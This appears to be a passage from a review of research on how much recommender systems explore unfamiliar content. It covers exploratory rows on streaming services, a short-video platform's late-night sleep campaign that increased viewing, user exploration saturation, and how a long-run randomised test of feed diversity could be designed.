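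Platforms can also lose less engagement to exploration by choosing where on the page to do it. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes a television streaming service with more than 100 million monthly users that puts exploratory recommendations in a special row, at a depth on the page where people already engage less. In Besbes and colleagues' model, this sacrifices little engagement because the popular items stay available above. But fewer people scroll that far, so the service learns more slowly and most users' effective exposure changes little.

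Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* that users benefit from discovering new interests even if the platform's predictions don't improve. They used offline analysis and live experiments to study how the accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity of recommendations relate to whether casual users become regular ones. They connect serendipity, meaning content that is both unexpected and relevant, to a better long-term experience. That connection fits the acquired-taste and user-learning models better than the basic bandit, where variety has no value once the platform knows a user's favourite category. However, serendipity could also correlate with becoming a regular user because people who use a service more find more on it that surprises them.

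### A sleep campaign that increased use

One field experiment tested forced exploration by accident. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) study a campaign by a large Chinese short-video platform to discourage late-night viewing. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform gave extra weight to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a randomly chosen 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of these videos appeared in their feed.

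The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group. Slightly under half of the increase in total use persisted for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. The campaign had no effect on users who never opened the app at night, or on time spent watching live streams, which a different system recommends.

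Luo and colleagues attribute this to incomplete learning, in which the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely showed them any. They add that updating a recommender is costly, so weak evidence may leave the system in an "inaction zone" where nothing changes. The campaign produced stronger evidence, the system updated its estimates, and users got feeds that suited them better.

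On the Chinese platform, engagement rose at once and stayed higher. If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, its system was exploring too little even for maximising engagement. That would be a different failure from the one in the worked example, where forcing the platform to keep exploring would have lowered its discounted engagement.

The changes in people's feeds offer some support for this. Games, anime and sports, which had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content, gained share, while books, cars and news lost it. Categories that had appeared with celebrity content more often before the campaign gained more. But celebrity entertainment was only 0.6% above its normal share in the following weeks, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the platform had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities.

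The average mix of categories in users' feeds also barely changed. The reported shifts add up to about 0.4% of recommendations moving from one category to another after the campaign, or fewer than two of the roughly 400 videos in an average daily feed. Luo and colleagues think the platform also became better at choosing videos within each category, since users became more likely to watch its recommendations in almost every category. If so, forced exploration raised engagement with almost no effect on the average mix.

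Even then, the effect is surprisingly large. The boost put at most one short video into a treated user's feed, out of roughly 3,200 recommendations in eight days. Only 18.5% of the treatment group saw one of the videos, compared with 2.3% of the control group. For users who saw one because of the boost, the estimates imply that late-night use rose by 93%. It seems unlikely that a recommender could learn so much about a person from their response to one video.

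Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out another explanation, that a friendly message from a celebrity made people fonder of the app. They expected the system to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is strong evidence that a brief intervention can have lasting effects on engagement, but weaker evidence that learning by the recommender caused those effects.

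### When more exploration stops helping

People probably differ in how much unfamiliar content they want. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define a user as saturated when further exploration no longer raises their expected utility:

∂E[U | E] / ∂E ≤ 0

where U is the user's utility and E is the amount of exploration. They looked for this point in records of film ratings from MovieLens and music listening from Last.fm, using four standard recommendation methods. They measured exploration by the entropy of the recommended items across groups of similar content. Their main proxy for utility was whether the next item the user chose was on the recommended list.

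The benefits stopped at different points for different users and methods. On Last.fm, one method became steadily less successful as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. Results for films changed less. The benefits tended to stop earlier for users with short histories, so a uniform amount of exploration may suit them worst.

This conflicts with the simplest reading of the bandit model, in which the platform should explore most with new users because it has the least data on them. The departure models offer one way to reconcile the two, since new users may also be the quickest to leave after a poor recommendation.

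However, this evidence is weaker than evidence from a live test, partly because the people in these records never saw the recommendations. A method gets credit only for predicting what they went on to choose by themselves, not for suggesting something unfamiliar that they would have loved. Varied lists will therefore tend to score badly whatever users would think of them. The amount of exploration also depended on the method and the user rather than being random, and people with short histories are harder to predict regardless of exploration.

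If people do differ, a platform could adjust the amount of variety for each of them. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes such a system, which a platform tested live. The system estimates whether a user currently wants to explore or to see something familiar, and diversifies the feed accordingly. Someone who opens the app for a favourite series would get less variety than when they are browsing. A fixed minimum for every category would apply equally to both visits.

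### The missing long-run comparison

No study described here tracks the range of what one person sees for years and compares it with a credible estimate of what they would otherwise have seen. The sock-puppet audit found that most amplification occurred within 200 videos, which the average user of the Chinese platform watches in half a day. That user would take two and a half days to watch the 1,000 videos in the donated histories. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days, and the randomised MovieLens experiment lasted six months.

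Nguyen and colleagues (2014), whose field study prompted *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, tracked the content of films that MovieLens users rated over time. The range of content narrowed both for users who followed recommendations and for those who ignored them, but it narrowed less for those who followed them. Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

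A better test would randomly assign people to different amounts of exploration for several years. Both groups should receive the platform's other improvements, because freezing the algorithm for one group, as Netflix did for two months, would eventually mean comparing a modern system with an obsolete one. The test would need to record both what the platform showed people and what they watched, using categories fixed in advance.

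An experiment need not be large. If the entropy of people's feeds has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in average entropy.

Keeping track of participants would be harder. If more people abandon one version of the feed, those who remain will differ from those who remain with the other, and comparing the two groups could mislead even though assignment was random, as the earlier example of opera and pop fans illustrates. Researchers would have to follow people after they left. They would also need to know what participants saw on other platforms, since a person whose feed on one app has narrowed to football may be discovering jazz on another. Data donations like those Vombatkere and colleagues used could supply some of this information if the same people donated their histories from several platforms.
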